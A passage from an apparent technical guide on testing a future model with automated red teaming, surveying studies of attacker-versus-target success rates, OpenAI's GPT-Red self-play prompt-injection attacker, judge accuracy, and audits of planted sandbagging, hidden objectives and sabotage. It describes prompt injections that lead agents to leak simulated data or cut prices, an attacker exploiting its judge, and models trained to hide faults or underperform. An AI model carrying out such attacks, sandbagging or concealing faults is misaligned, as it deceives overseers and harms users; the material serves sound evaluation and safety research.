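The last column uses the constants that the appendix lists for individual targets. Without the four early Llama models, which the forecast also excludes, b is positive for 19 of the remaining 23 targets, and the medians are k = 1.45 and b = 1.23. It is unclear why these differ so much from the published median curve. An earlier version of the paper described an attacker as highly effective while it matches or exceeds the target, which fits a success rate of 77% better than one of 31%. Both sets of constants show success falling steeply as the target becomes stronger relative to the attacker, but their absolute rates differ too much for builders to rely on.

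They can avoid the problem by measuring the level on M and taking only the slope from the formula. Each one-unit increase in the target's capability divides the attacker's odds of success by e^k, which is about 5.6 when k is 1.73. Suppose N is one unit more capable than M. (A rise from 62% to 82% on MMLU-Pro is about one unit.) If the attacker succeeds against M in 60% of cases, its odds of success are 1.5 against M and 1.5 / 5.6, or 0.27, against N, which gives a predicted success rate of 21%. Across the 23 targets, k ranged from 0.92 to 2.31, which would put the prediction anywhere from 13% to 37%. If the builders then record 2% against N, the change in general capability probably doesn't explain all of the drop, and they should look for another cause.

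### Where general capability is a poor guide

The three Llama 2 models and the smaller Llama 3 model resisted attacks much better than their MMLU-Pro scores would suggest. The smallest Llama 2 model scored about 21%. Its own fitted curve predicts that an attacker scoring 62% would succeed on about 12% of requests, while the median curve predicts 91%. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that safety training explains the difference. Llama 2 is known to refuse too much, sometimes even harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained against attacks of this kind. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. This agrees with Ganguli and colleagues' results from human attackers. If N's developer changes the safety training between M and N, the slope alone may give a bad prediction.

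The formula also fitted some of the strongest targets poorly. It explained between 60% and 82% of the variation in success rates for most of the open targets, but only about 30% for OpenAI's o3 and for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attacker in the study was as capable as these two targets, so the data covered only the lower end of the curve, where success rates are low and chance matters more. Test builders need this part of the curve most, because it describes attacks on models stronger than the attacker. However, the curve for the Qwen2.5 family roughly predicted results for the closed reasoning models, which were not used to fit it.

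MMLU-Pro becomes less useful as models approach a perfect score. The difference between 97% and 98% adds as much to the gap as the difference between 62% and 71%, but a few wrong answer keys could produce that one-point difference. Builders working on a frontier model would need a harder benchmark or a combined index, and would have to re-estimate the slope for it. A simpler gap, the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores, fitted slightly better, but Panfilov and colleagues preferred the logit because they expect it to work better for future models.

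A general benchmark also measures an attacker's skill only indirectly. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in the social sciences than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, but they stress that a correlation doesn't establish this, and more capable models score higher on nearly everything. The explanation is at least plausible for the dishonest manager, since a model that writes excellent code may be a poor choice for that role if it can't think of a convincing reason to leave a fault in the program.

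The choice of requests also affects the results. When Panfilov and colleagues switched to ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests that concentrates on catastrophic risks, attackers succeeded more often, so it was not harder to get answers to requests about worse harms. Success still rose with attacker capability in a similar way.

### The forecast for human red teamers

Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to estimate how long people will remain useful as attackers. They assumed a human expert scores 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and kept that score fixed while the targets improved. The published curve predicts that the human would have a success rate of 31% against an equally capable target, 11% against one scoring 95%, and under 1% against one scoring 99%. With the middle values of the separate fits, the last two figures become 53% and 9%. Success declines in both versions, but only the published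 curve implies that human red teaming is already close to useless against a very strong model.

No people took part in the experiment, and the forecast models a person as a language model with a certain exam score. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people keep learning and can reuse a trick that worked on an earlier request. People have also found strategies that automated methods had not produced and that worked on many models. The forecast is therefore a reason to expect unaided human attacks to become less productive, but it is weak evidence about when that will happen or about how well people will do when they work with an automated attacker.

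### What the builders can do about a negative gap

The simplest remedy is to use the strongest model available. Before N exists, this is often M. Later it may be an unfinished copy of N, which would nearly close the gap, much as Perez and colleagues did when they used Gopher to attack itself. But a copy of N may fail to think of the attacks that would work on N, for the same reason that N is unprepared for them. A model that deliberately performs badly in tests could also do so as both attacker and target. It is safer to use N's copy alongside a strong model from another developer. It is also safer to choose between candidate attackers by how often they succeed against M, since general benchmarks measure attacking skill imperfectly.

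The judge inside the attack loop, which scores each reply so that the attacker can adjust, may not need to be a strong model. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed only the judge. The choice of judge made almost no difference when they counted a success on any of 25 attempts, but stronger judges gave better results when they counted only the attempt the judge had ranked highest. Stronger judges therefore helped to select the best message without helping the attacker to write better ones. The study used one attack method and two fairly weak attackers, so the result may not hold for attackers that make better use of feedback. It suggests spending money on the attacker first, and scoring every attempt afterwards with a separate judge whose accuracy the builders have checked.

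Another option is to give the attacker more attempts. If each attempt on a case succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, 25 attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and 100 attempts give 87%. But attempts by the same attacker on the same case are rarely independent. If half the cases are beyond the attacker's ability, no number of attempts will take the success rate above 50%. The attempt limit should also reflect what a real attacker could do. A dishonest manager can't ask the same programmer a hundred times without someone noticing, but a person with an anonymous chatbot account might be able to.

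In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, the two attack methods that refined individual messages did best overall for a given number of messages, but the conversational and persuasion methods did better on the more robust targets. The builders should therefore try several methods, because the one that works best on M may not work best on N.

When the automated attacker gets stuck, people can also suggest an approach it has not tried and let it produce variations. Large developers combine these options. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports working with human experts and outside testers, and using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many requests. OpenAI also says it will continue automated red teaming during deployment.

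The remaining option is to train a model specifically to attack. Such a model might be far better at attacking than its general test scores suggest, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that their formula would not account for this. They also cite earlier findings that attackers trained against one target often do badly against newer ones. This is a problem for a builder preparing for N, who needs an attacker that works on a model it wasn't trained against.

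### GPT-Red's training loop

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to train such an attacker on a large scale. OpenAI started with a copy of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it with about as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker is meant mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the target reads, such as an email or a web page, or placed in a user's message to override the developer's rules.

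GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which attacker and target improve by competing. In each round, the program picks a task, a target model, a goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker may insert text. The goal might be to make the target send simulated private data to an outside address. The attacker drafts an attack, uses a tool to try it on the target, reads the result and revises the draft. It submits a final version when it chooses to stop or runs out of time. A mixture of ordinary programs and language models checks that the attack obeys the rules, and an attack that breaks them gets no reward. The program then inserts the attack and lets the target continue its task. The attacker gets a reward if a valid attack makes the target fail. The target gets one if it resists the attack and also finishes its original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

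The rules are meant to keep the attacker realistic. It can change only one tool's output or a few unprotected files, and it sees only part of the target's work before it writes its attack. In practice sessions, however, it gets more information than most real attackers would. It sometimes sees everything the target did after reading a draft attack, along with the probabilities the target assigned to each word.

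Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker with no special training succeeded much more often when it learned from each attempt on the target than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of attempts. So for N's builders, 25 attempts with feedback make a stronger test than 25 independent ones.

During self-play, the attacker's success rose when it found a new kind of attack and fell when the target learned to resist it. This process could cycle, with the attacker forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by saving copies of both sides during training and testing them against each other. Later attackers did better against nearly all the saved targets, from both early and late in training. In a separate comparison, targets that trained against a learning attacker became more robust than targets that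 trained against a fixed one.

The attacker also learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. In one case, the target's instructions prohibited unusual symbols, and the attacker's prompt called for an answer in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as common. Any team that rewards an attacker based on a judge's verdicts should expect it to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target's.

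### Many targets, and ordinary tasks turned into tests

When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single target, it often settled on a narrow group of attacks, as Perez and colleagues' attacker had in 2022. Similarly, when they trained only the attacker and kept the target fixed, the attacker became very good against that target but did worse against others.

Using many targets reduced the problem, especially when they were robust to different kinds of attack. In one experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine fixed models. Wallace and colleagues then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each target. That adaptability is useful for testing N, because the builders can't know N's weaknesses in advance. An attacker that relies on one trick, even an excellent one,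 fails completely if N's training has removed the weakness it exploits.

The final version of GPT-Red trained against a range of earlier models up to GPT-5.5 and could find successful attacks on all of them. Attacks from its training worked up to nearly twice as often on older GPT-5 models as on newer ones.

OpenAI needed a very large number of situations for this training and made most of them from tasks it already used to train its models for ordinary work. A task might ask the target to search the web, sort email or fix a program. The conversion program interrupts the task at one point and lets the attacker edit something the target is about to read. The original task keeps its check for success, so only the attacker's goal needs a new one. The method helps when the target's capability is unknown because the tests become longer and more complex as the developer adds harder tasks for its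 newest model. N's builders could convert M's ordinary repair tasks the same way, by adding a message from the manager at some point in each.

A converted task has the same limits as the original, though. It only shows how the target handles interference with work its developer has already thought of. It also may not be hard enough for N, because tasks that are hard enough to train today's model may be easy for the next one.

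### Keeping the strongest attacks for evaluation

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to produce attacks for training GPT-5.6. A model can learn to recognise the attacks in its training data without becoming robust to others, so Wallace and colleagues had to hold some back. They ran each attack several times against a target model to find the attack's average success rate. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. This split gives some idea of how GPT-5.6 will cope with attacks stronger than those it trained on, which matters because real attackers will improve after release. A random split would have tested it only on attacks of the same strength as those in its training.

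They also held out one dataset from each field, such as web search, and the whole field of agentic coding, in which a model works on software over many steps. On these sets of strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, and it was more robust than its predecessors on every set. Scoring errors made it impossible for any model to reach 100% on some sets.

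A similar split would suit the dishonest manager's arguments. The builders could rank them by how often they persuaded M, give the developer the weaker half for N's training, and keep the stronger half secret. But an argument that failed with M might work on N, so it would make sense to also keep a random sample of the weaker arguments secret, to check whether the ranking holds for N.

### How GPT-Red compares with people and with GPT-5.5

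OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (15 July 2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The scenarios came from a 2025 public competition and differed from GPT-Red's training tasks.

The difference is large, but GPT-Red also had the tool for trying drafts on the target. To separate the effects of the tool and the training, Wallace and colleagues tested ordinary GPT-5.5 in the same scenarios. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without trying it first, it did about as well as the people. With the tool it did much better, and GPT-Red with the tool did best. The tool therefore accounts for part of GPT-Red's advantage over people, and its special training accounts for the rest. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. The comparison could not test this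 because both sides were given the same fixed scenarios.

In a smaller experiment, the training helped on the harder tasks. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten tasks, with three runs per model. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. If the test had contained only the easy tasks, the attackers would have looked equally good. The same ceiling effect can hide differences between targets. Builders who compare candidate attackers on M should include some cases that M nearly always resists.

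OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. This is a single case, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on the real system, at least when the simulation closely resembles it.

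### A robust target or an outpaced attacker

When OpenAI set GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 in a copy of the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded. Wallace and colleagues averaged this figure over all attempts, so it is not an attack success rate, which counts cases. Suppose GPT-Red makes ten attempts at each scenario and 4% of all attempts succeed. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, GPT-Red will succeed at least once in about a third of the scenarios. If all the successes come from scenarios where every attempt works, it will succeed in only 4% of scenarios. The announcement's 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so comparing it with the GPT-5.6 figure probably exaggerates the improvement.

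OpenAI reports an even lower figure for direct prompt injections, which are placed in a user's or developer's message. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded.

These low figures could mean that GPT-5.6 has become robust to prompt injections in general, or that GPT-Red is no longer good enough to test it. Several results favour a real improvement in robustness. GPT-Red still breaks the earlier models, so it is a competent attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition (the scoring program wrongly counted one as a success), and it resisted more attacks than earlier models even in coding, which its attack training had left out. OpenAI says it found no loss of ordinary capability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests, so the model did not become safer just by doing less. GPT-Red started from the immediate predecessor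 of GPT-5.6, so the gap in general capability between attacker and target is probably too small to explain such a low success rate by itself.

But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks that GPT-Red wrote. The early Llama models show that such training can make a model resist known attack methods far better than its general capability would suggest, but this resistance doesn't show how the model would handle an attacker that uses different methods. GPT-Red had also stopped training before the test against GPT-5.6. During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell each time the target caught up and recovered when the attacker found something new. The test therefore measures GPT-Red just after the target has caught up, before GPT-Red could learn new attacks. Some of the strongest attacks on unfamiliar tasks succeeded nearly half the time, so the model still has weaknesses.

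Both readings are probably partly right. GPT-5.6 is clearly harder to attack than its predecessors, but the 4% figure is a poor guide to how it would fare against a better attacker. Continuing to train GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 would help settle the question. If GPT-Red's success rate stayed near zero after a long run, the case that GPT-5.6 is robust would be much stronger. If it rose to 30%, the original figure would mostly have reflected an outdated attacker.

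Before N arrives, its builders can prepare a check that takes fewer resources by saving several versions of their attacker from different points in its training and measuring each one against M. They then run all of them against N. If three versions succeed against N in 1%, 5% and 20% of cases, success is rising with the attacker's skill, and a better attacker would probably do better still. If all three stay near 1% while their success against M rises steeply, N is more likely to be robust, although all three may be too weak to succeed. The builders should keep at least one strong attacker entirely out of N's training, preferably one based on a different family of models, so that N has not been trained against its style of attack.

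Even a reliable result would cover only the attacks that GPT-Red is good at. Wallace and colleagues write that it has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages, and on requests for prohibited content. The dishonest manager is an attack of the second kind, because he presses N over a whole conversation. If a team used GPT-Red to play the manager and recorded few failures, it would have more reason to suspect that the attacker was too weak than OpenAI has for prompt injections.

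All the results for GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI, which trained both the attacker and the target, chose which attacks to hold back and scored the outcomes. Some of the material, including the competition's scenarios and human attacks, came from outside, but OpenAI ran those tests too. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases to prevent misuse. This is sensible, but outside researchers would need OpenAI's cooperation to repeat the central measurement. They can more easily test GPT-5.6 with their own attackers, which would also be a better check on robustness because GPT-5.6 would not have trained against those attackers.

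## Checking the judges and the tests against known answers

Panfilov and colleagues found that the judge inside an attack loop can be fairly weak. The judge that produces the final count has to be accurate, though, and its accuracy depends partly on the target model. The builders have to choose a judge before N exists, so they test candidates on M's answers. M might hide a fault by deleting a safety check and leaving an obvious gap, while N might disguise one as a sensible way to make the program faster and explain it convincingly. A judge that catches M's faults may therefore miss N's.

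Suppose the judge catches 90% of M's hidden faults but only 40% of N's. If M leaves a hidden fault in 10% of programs and N in 20%, the team records faults in 9% of M's programs and 8% of N's. N then looks slightly safer than M, although it leaves hidden faults twice as often.

### How a judge's errors distort the failure rate

A judge can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm over a harmless conversation. If p is the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, then:

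measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The table applies this to 1,000 conversations and a judge that catches 70% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations.

| Real failures | Caught | Missed | False alarms | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 300 | 210 | 90 | 14 | 30% | 22.4% |

When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correctly flagged failures. In the first row, the measured rate is nearly three times the true one, and about three quarters of the flagged conversations are harmless. When failures are common, misses outnumber false alarms, so the measured rate is too low.

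If the builders read the 27 flagged conversations in the first row and discard the false alarms, the measured rate falls to 0.7%. The three missed failures are among the 973 conversations that the judge passed, and a random sample of 100 of these has about a 28% chance of containing at least one.

It is also possible to rearrange the formula and estimate the true rate from the measured one:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

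This works reasonably well when failures are common, but for rare failures the answer depends almost entirely on f, the false-alarm rate. If the measured rate is 2.7% and f is 2%, the true rate is 1%. Builders who wrongly believe that f is 1.5% would get about 1.7%, and if they believe it is 3%, they would get a negative number.

To estimate s, they need many conversations that they already know are failures. A judge that catches all of 10 known failures could still miss up to 26% of similar ones (at 95% confidence). If it catches all of 60, the limit falls to about 5%.

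Errors in published results can be far larger than in this example. Jiang, Jing and colleagues (2024) compared an automatic attack success rate with human evaluation in *Automated Progressive Red Teaming*. For one attack on GPT-4o, the automatic rate was 38.8% and the human rate was 1%. For a different attack on Vicuna, an open model, the automatic rate was 37.5% and the human rate was 70%. The human evaluators counted only replies that were both unsafe and useful. This stricter standard may explain why the human rate was lower for GPT-4o, but not why it was higher for Vicuna.

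AISI warns that automatic judges can prefer answers that are longer, have a particular style or contain certain keywords, and that evaluators need to test a judge's reliability on the specific task. These preferences are a particular problem when the target model changes. If N writes longer and more polished explanations than M, a judge with these preferences may score the two models differently even when they otherwise behave the same.

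### What Bloom's two checks covered

The developers of Bloom, Anthropic's tool for measuring a single behaviour, checked it against both human scores and models with known behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. First, a model reads a description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and works out what to measure. It then writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the target. In the third stage, it plays the user and simulates the tools while the target responds. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the set. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

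For the first check, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same ones. They measured agreement using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two judges rank the transcripts the same way and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Anthropic reports 0.47 for GPT-5, 0.27 for o4-mini and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The choice of judge therefore matters a lot, and a generally strong model may be a poor judge.

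Some of this difference may come from the judge's prompts, which Gupta and colleagues had revised in response to mistakes by the Claude models. They think this partly explains why Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did best. GPT-5 might have done better with prompts written for it. It also often changed its score when it judged the same transcript again, while Claude Sonnet 4 almost never did. Such consistency is useful but doesn't show that the scores are correct, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

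Forty transcripts are enough to show that Opus 4.1 is a better judge than GPT-5 under these prompts, but too few to measure its accuracy precisely. The 95% interval for its correlation runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.92. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each.

A correlation doesn't give the rate of misses or false alarms either. If a judge scored every transcript two points lower than a person would, the correlation would still be 1, but a transcript that deserved an 8 would get a 6 and drop out of the count. Gupta and colleagues checked for this and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most often at the top and bottom of the scale. Some of the few large disagreements involved highly technical transcripts. This is a concern for N's tests, which consist of technical work and may become more technical as N improves.

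For the second check, the researchers instructed Claude models to show ten unusual behaviours, or quirks, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. The judge could not see the instructions. Bloom generated 50 conversations for each version, repeated this three times, and clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. For example, about 70% of transcripts scored high when the model was instructed to defend the dignity of inanimate objects, compared with almost none for the ordinary version. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

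This check covers the whole test, including the model that holds the conversation. When GPT-5 held the conversations testing for a quirk in which the target becomes increasingly enthusiastic, the average scores of the two versions differed by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 for the other models. A team using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was absent.

However, a test can separate two versions of a model and still measure the wrong rate. Bloom detected deference in 43% to 45% of transcripts from a model instructed to defer to users even when they were wrong. The model may have deferred that often, or Bloom may have missed many cases. The quirks also came from plain instructions, and the models did not try to hide them from a judge. The check therefore does not show how well Bloom would work on a trained behaviour that the target conceals, or on a target more capable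 than the judge.

Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom is less suitable for questions with an objectively correct answer, such as whether code works, because judge models may not be capable enough. For N, it would be better for a program or a specialist to check whether the repaired software contains a fault, and for the judge to assess only the conversation, such as whether N agreed to the manager's request and what it told the reviewer.

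### Planting a hidden capability

In the quirk experiment, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the behaviour. Nobody knows the truth about a model's natural behaviour, so a planted fault serves as a substitute. Developers can plant a fault through prompting or training, then score a test on whether it finds the fault.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues used this idea to test elicitation in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The researchers could therefore measure the model's real ability by using the password. They then tried to bring out the hidden ability by training the model further without the password.

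For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations but requires a way to recognise correct answers. It recovered most of the ability in coding, but did badly in mathematics when the imitated model was so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

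The result with weak demonstrations matters most for a new frontier model. If N can hide a fault better than any available specialist, the builders' demonstrations will be worse than N's best work, and training on them may not reveal all of N's ability.

A model is sandbagging when it hides its ability in tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at AISI trained two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and a second team tried to tell them apart. The first team gave some models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the second. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and flagged all three benign models.

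In the next phase, the second team could also train the models and had 80 more person-hours. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on one correct answer to the test in question restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. This matters less for N's capability tests, because the builders mainly want to know what N can do, and they can learn that by training it a little on the task, even if they never learn whether it was holding back.

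### How often audits find planted behaviours

Other studies plant a tendency instead of a capability. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which four teams of researchers investigated a model without knowing that it had been given a hidden objective. Three of the teams found it. A result from one model is weak evidence about auditing in general, and people who know the answer can't repeat the exercise.

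In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret preference for one country's interests. They planted every behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

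With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which another model writes many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Some tools that helped with the easiest group made results worse for harder ones, so a team that tested its tools only on the easiest group would have chosen poor tools for the harder ones.

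Summaries of Petri transcripts lowered the overall rate slightly, to 30.9%, but changed which behaviours the investigator found. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's default seeds, which are mostly about high-stakes sabotage, so the result probably reflects the choice of seeds more than the tool.

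All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, and the benchmark does not penalise wrong guesses. It therefore measures misses but not false alarms, which were the main problem in Taylor and colleagues' game.

To test Anthropic's own audit, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign ones. A researcher with access to the automated audit identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated audit on its own pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

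The judge nearly always scored individual transcripts correctly. The main weakness was that the evidence disappeared when the system averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 9 points higher than the rest, the average rises by only 0.09 points. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. N's builders should do the same, since a rare hidden fault would barely change an average.

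| Study | What the researchers planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Ten quirks, by instruction | Nine separated from the ordinary model |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage in three of five models | All five classified correctly with a human; one saboteur found without |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviours in 56 models trained not to confess | Found in 35.5% of runs by conversation, 58.0% with the best tool |
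| Taylor and colleagues | Sandbagging in two of five models, with decoys | One, then two, of five classified correctly |

The studies differ too much to compare their percentages directly, but audits clearly did worse when the researchers had tried to conceal the behaviour. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of how well the behaviour was hidden.

### Whether planted faults are easier to find than natural ones

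The main objection to all these studies is that natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. A planted fault comes from brief training on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a natural fault might be spread more widely.

Greenblatt and colleagues have some direct evidence for the objection. They compared models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training with models that learned to hide it later. Unlocking the ability took two to four times as much data in the first group. These were toy models with 18 million parameters, but natural faults may also develop over a long period of training.

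An audit that passes a test on planted faults can still miss natural ones. Anthropic's audit had passed its blind test shortly before METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected there might be more.

But some planted faults are probably harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues' first team was trying to fool the second, as a dishonest developer might. They point out that a model that works out for itself when to underperform may reveal this in its written reasoning, while their models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it. The models in AuditBench were also trained not to confess, and a model with a natural fault might not have had such training.

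Careless planting can also make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined published models with planted behaviours. One set had learned a hidden rule for answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. These models had also learned to give one-word answers, so they gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them by a gentler method, which preserved more of their general ability. In the models that recovered the most general ability, the hidden rule also became easier to find with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second set of 19 models.

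This complicates the objection, because the more natural models were easier to read. The evidence comes from one kind of tool and from models with one or two billion parameters, so it may not apply to a conversational audit of a frontier model. Still, it suggests that planted faults can be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, depending on how researchers plant them.

Builders should therefore plant the same fault in several ways and report each detection rate separately. They should also check that the altered model is otherwise normal. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing it with the original on general knowledge, conversation and reasoning style, and then mixing the two models' weights (the numbers that a model learns in training):

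new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

The fault is at full strength when q = 1 and absent when q = 0. Wang and colleagues use the mixture to repair damage from training, but it could also produce versions of the fault at different strengths. If an audit finds the fault in M at q = 1 and q = 0.7 but misses it at 0.4, the builders learn roughly how weak a fault the audit can detect. An audit that misses the full-strength version is not ready to be used on N.

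### When a hard task is a broken task

Known answers can be wrong too, and the errors tend to be concentrated in the hardest tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 software problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

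In 35.5% of the audited problems, the automatic tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

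The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for a strong model, and the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. The benchmark's remaining difficulty therefore came largely from faulty tests.

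Broken tasks also make up a larger share of the failures as the target improves. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks fails 95 of them, so about a third of its failures come from broken tasks. For a model that solves 99%, the share is 84%. The same set of tests could therefore be good enough for M but misleading about N's weaknesses.

Some models passed tests that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems, and in one case its reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about the benchmark, with a judge to grade the answers. All three could reproduce details of some problems or solutions, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. N's builders could keep a few tasks that can't be solved from the description alone. If N solves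 them, it has probably seen the answers.

### A procedure for checking tests and judges

Before the builders add a hard task to N's tests, a specialist who did not write it should solve it from the description that N will get. The builders can then run the scoring program on that solution, on a correct solution that takes a different approach, and on a plausible wrong one. If the program rejects either correct solution or accepts the wrong one, they should repair or remove the task. Reading the task is not enough, since three experts independently reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and still missed faults that OpenAI later found.

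The judge needs similar examples. For the dishonest manager, they should include a program with a deliberately hidden fault, a program with an honest mistake, and a conversation in which the target refuses. The honest mistake is important because a judge may confuse poor work with sabotage. When Treutlein and colleagues had a model look for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, it reported such flaws even in the benign models.

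N doesn't exist yet, so it can't write the hidden faults. Specialists can write some, with as much time as they need. The builders can also have M write several hundred and keep those that a careful human reviewer misses. These will be closer than M's typical attempts to what N might produce.

For the conversations, two people should grade the same sample without seeing each other's grades, the judge's verdict or the name of the model. The experts' written standard also has to cover awkward cases such as a target that cheats. The percentage of cases on which the two graders agree can be misleading when failures are rare. If each grader flags 5% of conversations at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

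kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With 95% observed agreement, kappa is 0.47, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If kappa is low, people don't agree with each other reliably, so the builders should clarify the standard before they blame the judge for disagreeing with them.

The sample to recheck should include conversations that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Teams tend to look hardest at surprising or unwelcome results. If they recheck only the recorded failures, they remove false alarms but leave the misses, so every round of checking makes the target look safer. In capability tests, rechecking only the tasks that the target failed can only raise its score, which makes it look less safe.

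The builders have to repeat these checks when N arrives, and again after any major change to its training, tools or style of answer. They can ask specialists to write 20 new hidden faults that resemble N's work and mix them with N's conversations. A judge that catches 90% will find about 18 and one that catches 40% will find about 8, so even this small set would expose a serious decline. If the judge itself changes, it should also grade the old conversations from M, because otherwise the team can't tell whether a difference between M and N comes from the target or the judge. *Skewed Score*, a paper from AISI, proposes a statistical model that estimates the judge's biases and the target's performance together, which would let the team include the remaining uncertainty about the judge in N's final score.

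## Running the tests on the new model and correcting them

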